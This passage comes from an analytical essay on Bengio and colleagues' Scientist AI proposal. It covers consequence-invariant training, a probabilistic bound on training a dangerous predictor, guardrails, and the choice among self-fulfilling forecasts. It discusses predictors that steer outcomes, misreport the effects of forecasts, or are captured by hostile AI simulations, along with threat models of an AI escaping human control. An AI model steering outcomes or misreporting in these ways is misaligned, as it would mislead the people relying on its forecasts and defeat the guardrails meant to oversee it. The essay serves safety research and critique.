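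A predictor trained this way can therefore forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues require this ability because the guardrail depends on it.

They also give a mathematical definition, based on rearranging possible futures. An allowed rearrangement σ leaves the past alone and swaps future events without changing their probabilities under P₀, as when heads and tails trade places in every future coin toss. Training is invariant if it treats a predictor Q and its rearranged version σQ alike:

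chance of moving from σQ to σQ′ = chance of moving from Q to Q′.

Their example is a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. If a predictor announces a probability between 25% and 75% that the next move will be up, that becomes the true probability. A predictor could therefore steer the number to 10 by announcing 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. Swapping up and down turns this into a predictor that steers to −10. Invariant training can't favour either predictor, and a predictor that is itself invariant can't steer to either number.

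However, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this symmetry does not exclude a predictor that always pushes the number back towards 0, because such a predictor is its own mirror image. This gap matters because the predictor makes the world more predictable, and accuracy scores tend to reward that kind of steering. A Brier loss on published forecasts would also satisfy the symmetry here, even though it favours announcing 25% or 75% over 50% and the plain-language rule forbids it. Bengio and colleagues say that the exact relationship between the rule and the mathematical definition still needs study.

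Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to satisfy the plain-language rule. The predictor first learns how the world works from past data, then derives its beliefs about the future from that knowledge. A stop-gradient prevents errors in its beliefs about the future from changing what it learned about the past. They have not yet worked out whether this also satisfies the mathematical definition.

### From rare dangerous predictors to a bound

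Consequence-invariance removes a reason for training to produce a dangerous predictor, but training could still produce one by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even through the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a fixed limit over the whole period of use, compared with never answering. Their argument that this is unlikely has four steps:

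1. The harms they consider, such as an AI escaping human control, take many coordinated errors. The predictor would have to call one dangerous step after another safe, in a way that kept the same plan going.
2. Few of the possible predictors make errors in such a pattern. This has to hold among predictors with similar losses, and not only among all possible predictors.
3. Training favours predictors that fit the posterior, and nothing in it points towards the dangerous ones. It may still make them more common by accident, but only up to some factor.
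4. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is therefore at most that factor times the original share.

The last step is Theorem 5.26. Divide all predictors into bands of similar loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that share in any band. At every point in training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

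The total chance is the sum, over all bands, of the chance that training is in the band times the share of dangerous predictors there. That share is never more than C × R, and the chances of being in the various bands add up to 1, so the total chance is at most C × R.

The bands are necessary because training moves towards lower losses. Suppose one in a trillion poor predictors is dangerous, compared with one in a million good ones. Almost all random networks predict poorly, so the overall share before training is about one in a trillion. Training ends among the good predictors, so R has to be their share, one in a million. If training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times as common within a band (C = 1,000), the bound is one in a thousand. If C were a million, the bound would be 1, which rules out nothing.

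LawZero calls the work a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the paper. Bengio and colleagues more modestly describe the theorem as algebra, if one grants that training doesn't make dangerous predictors much more common. Almost all the difficulty lies in showing that C and R are small, and they say neither can be computed directly in practice.

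### What the assumptions have to deliver

| Assumption | What it must deliver | Its status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contextualisation | Claims enter the data as claims, and only verified facts as facts | Requirements, but no finished method |
| Honest loss | The posterior, and nothing else, has zero loss | A requirement for any future design |
| Rarity | Dangerous predictors are scarce at every level of loss | An informal argument, not established for any particular harm |
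| Limited enrichment | Training multiplies their share only modestly | Argued from the lack of any signal towards them |
| Adequate guardrail | Even a perfect predictor's released answers add little harm in total | Developers must check or assume it for each use |
| Neutral evidence | Nobody has chosen the data or starting distribution to cause harm | Outside the analysis |

Bengio and colleagues use a mental-health chatbot to illustrate how rare harmful predictors could be. A predictor acts as the chatbot's guardrail, and the harm is severe damage to the mental health of users who were healthy at first. This harm requires 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the chance that a predictor makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't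 assume independence.

The example's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent, because errors in a neural network often share a cause. A predictor that failed to recognise emotional dependence as harmful might get all 10,000 judgements wrong for that one reason. If 1% of predictors had this blind spot, that 1% would be dangerous.

The paper's appendix gives a more careful argument that treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a high-dimensional space. The errors are dangerous only if an unusually large share of that direction lies in the few dimensions that matter for the harm. Suppose errors can vary independently in 10,000 dimensions, 100 of which matter, and harm requires these 100 to account for a tenth of the total squared error instead of the expected hundredth. The chance of this is below 10⁻³¹³ by the paper's formula. But if errors vary in only 100 dimensions,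 one of which matters, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,400 by the same formula.

The strength of the argument therefore depends on how many independent ways a trained network can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues start from the enormous number of possible questions, but a network that generalises will make related errors on related questions. They acknowledge that harmful errors might not be rare if they lay in directions that the loss hardly penalises.

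A different problem with the guardrail is that many small risks can add up. Suppose it allows each answer to raise the log-odds of a harm by just under 0.1, and the harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the system gives no answers. If the increases add up over 100 answers, the chance could reach about 96%. A limit on each answer is therefore not enough, and Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed total risk among the answers.

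Several kinds of harm fall outside the bound altogether:

- Honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power can still do damage. Because the definition of danger relies on the posterior's own estimate of harm, it misses any hazard that the data don't reveal.
- People can deliberately misuse an honest predictor.
- Several predictors might interact in ways that the analysis of a single one doesn't cover.
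- An agent that uses the predictor as a component needs its own safety case.

Even if C turned out to be large, a predictor that keeps approaching the posterior would eventually become as safe as the posterior behind its guardrail, provided that the guardrail is adequate. But this simpler result doesn't guarantee safety at any particular stage before then, and developers always have to stop training at some point.

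### Who chooses a self-fulfilling answer

The programme changed its approach to forecasts that alter their own outcomes. Heitzig, Bengio and others proposed in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) that people ask only counterfactual questions. The simplest is how likely an event is if the answer has no effect on the world, for instance because somebody deletes it. In the petrol example the answer is 30%, which is too low once drivers have read it.

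Heitzig attributes the same proposal to Fornasiere and colleagues, but their March 2026 version would provide more information. During training, the predictor answers questions of the form "what would be the probability of event Y if you were to output q?" for various values of q. Together, the correct answers give the reaction function. The predictor gains nothing by steering, because each question already fixes the announcement. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers is still an open problem, since people can observe only what follows the announcement actually made.

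By July, Bengio and colleagues had settled on a rule for what to publish. They treat the release of an answer as an intervention, an action that sets the answer from outside, and write it as do(announce q). The scaffold looks for an answer that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)),

so the published forecast describes a world in which people have read it. For the petrol stations it is 40%. The predictor itself doesn't need a fixed point, because each question about an announcement has a single right answer under the posterior.

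If there are several fixed points, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of forecast. In the bank-run example, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, possible rules give different results:

- Fornasiere and colleagues mention picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the most uncertain one, the scaffold picks 60%, and a run becomes more likely than not. If bank runs are on the list of harms and the chance of one is 30% without a forecast, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold this answer.
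- Bengio and colleagues allow a preference for the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which is 10%.
- They also allow the scaffold to compare how well each forecast matches its own effects, but all three match exactly.

Heitzig proposes the least fixed point as a rule that leaves no discretion, but the rule yields a set of answers and the scaffold publishes only one.

If there is no fixed point, the scaffold publishes the answer that comes closest. In the example of the regulator who rescues any bank whose announced chance of failure is at least 50%, that answer is 50%. The regulator then rescues the bank and the real chance is 20%, so the forecast is 30 points too high.

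This arrangement moves the choice from a trained model into code that people can read, but the code still depends on the predictor's reports. If the predictor falsely reported that announcing 10% would lead to a 40% chance of a run, the scaffold would not treat 10% as a fixed point and might publish 90%. An audit of the rules for choosing would find nothing wrong. The protection against this is the argument that few predictors make coordinated errors, but a single error would be enough here. The guardrail might still catch it through a separate query about the harm.

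### Compared with conditioning a language model

Hubinger and colleagues could condition a model only on observations, such as a paper reporting a cure for a disease. Scientist AI should let a user ask whether the cure works. The answer is a probability, so the user doesn't have to worry that its most likely author is a hostile AI.

This advantage depends on whether the predictor interprets a factual question as intended. Otherwise it may report what informed people would say, which is the same problem as in the example of the vault and its camera. Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution. Their explainer has to put its reasons into words, and reasons that don't support the conclusion should raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could still hold beliefs that never appear in its stated reasons.

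A hostile AI's simulations may also be able to capture the posterior (anthropic capture), because a prior over all causal models that favours short programs is close to a general inductor. Bengio and colleagues reply that if a hostile agent came to dominate the predictor's explanations, people could find it by asking the predictor to explain its data. The predictor would also expect the hostile agent to do harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This reply is reasonable if the predictor expects its own answers to lead to harm. But the guardrail counts only the harm that an answer adds, so it would release an answer if the predictor expected the same harm whether or not it answered.

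The two proposals also differ in how they get new ideas. Users of a conditioned language model obtain research by having it predict what researchers would write. Fornasiere and colleagues would stop members of the public from asking how any agent would behave, since asking "what would an expert chemist do?" is an easy way to get dangerous instructions. In their design, a separate generator produces hypotheses and arguments. The generator is allowed to be biased or even misleading because the neutral predictor judges whatever it produces.

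Hubinger and colleagues expected predictors to be cheap to build because companies were already training language models. Bengio and colleagues don't plan to start from a language model, because it may already have picked up human goals from its training text. They argue that a predictor trained on labelled data could in principle reproduce a language model's next-word predictions with the same data, computing power and kind of network, but they have not tested this.

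### Objections and progress so far

One objection is that accuracy is itself a goal, and that a capable system might change the world to make it easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues answer that nothing measured after release affects the current training run, and that the predictor keeps no memory between questions. In ordinary training, however, honest and score-maximising models still have the same loss on historical data, as Hudson points out. Scientist AI's loss would also have to penalise wrong answers about the future, including answers to questions about harm.

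No outcomes exist yet to check such answers against, so training would test whether they are consistent with what the predictor has learned about causes. If developers can build a loss that does this, it will distinguish the two models before either influences anything. This is probably the most important difference from ordinary pre-training, and it depends on a loss for which the paper gives only the requirements.

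Another objection is that useful AI has to act, for instance by running experiments or searching databases, so companies will prefer agents. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold take these actions under explicit rules, with the predictor using the results only as evidence. They warn that training the predictor itself on the results of its actions would bring back the incentives they want to remove. As Hudson observed of predictors in general, a little extra software can turn one into an agent. The guarantee that Bengio and colleagues propose doesn't cover that agent.

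In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Bengio as "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. The support he and his colleagues published that year consists of arguments and proofs. Neither the March overview nor the July paper reports a trained Scientist AI or any measurements from one, and in September Lu and Bengio still referred to its "design requirements". Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is building the system step by step and testing each component at increasing scales.

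Bengio and colleagues propose several tests, including fine-tuning an existing language model on labelled data and comparing its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. Another is to train many predictors from different random starts and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search might have missed them.
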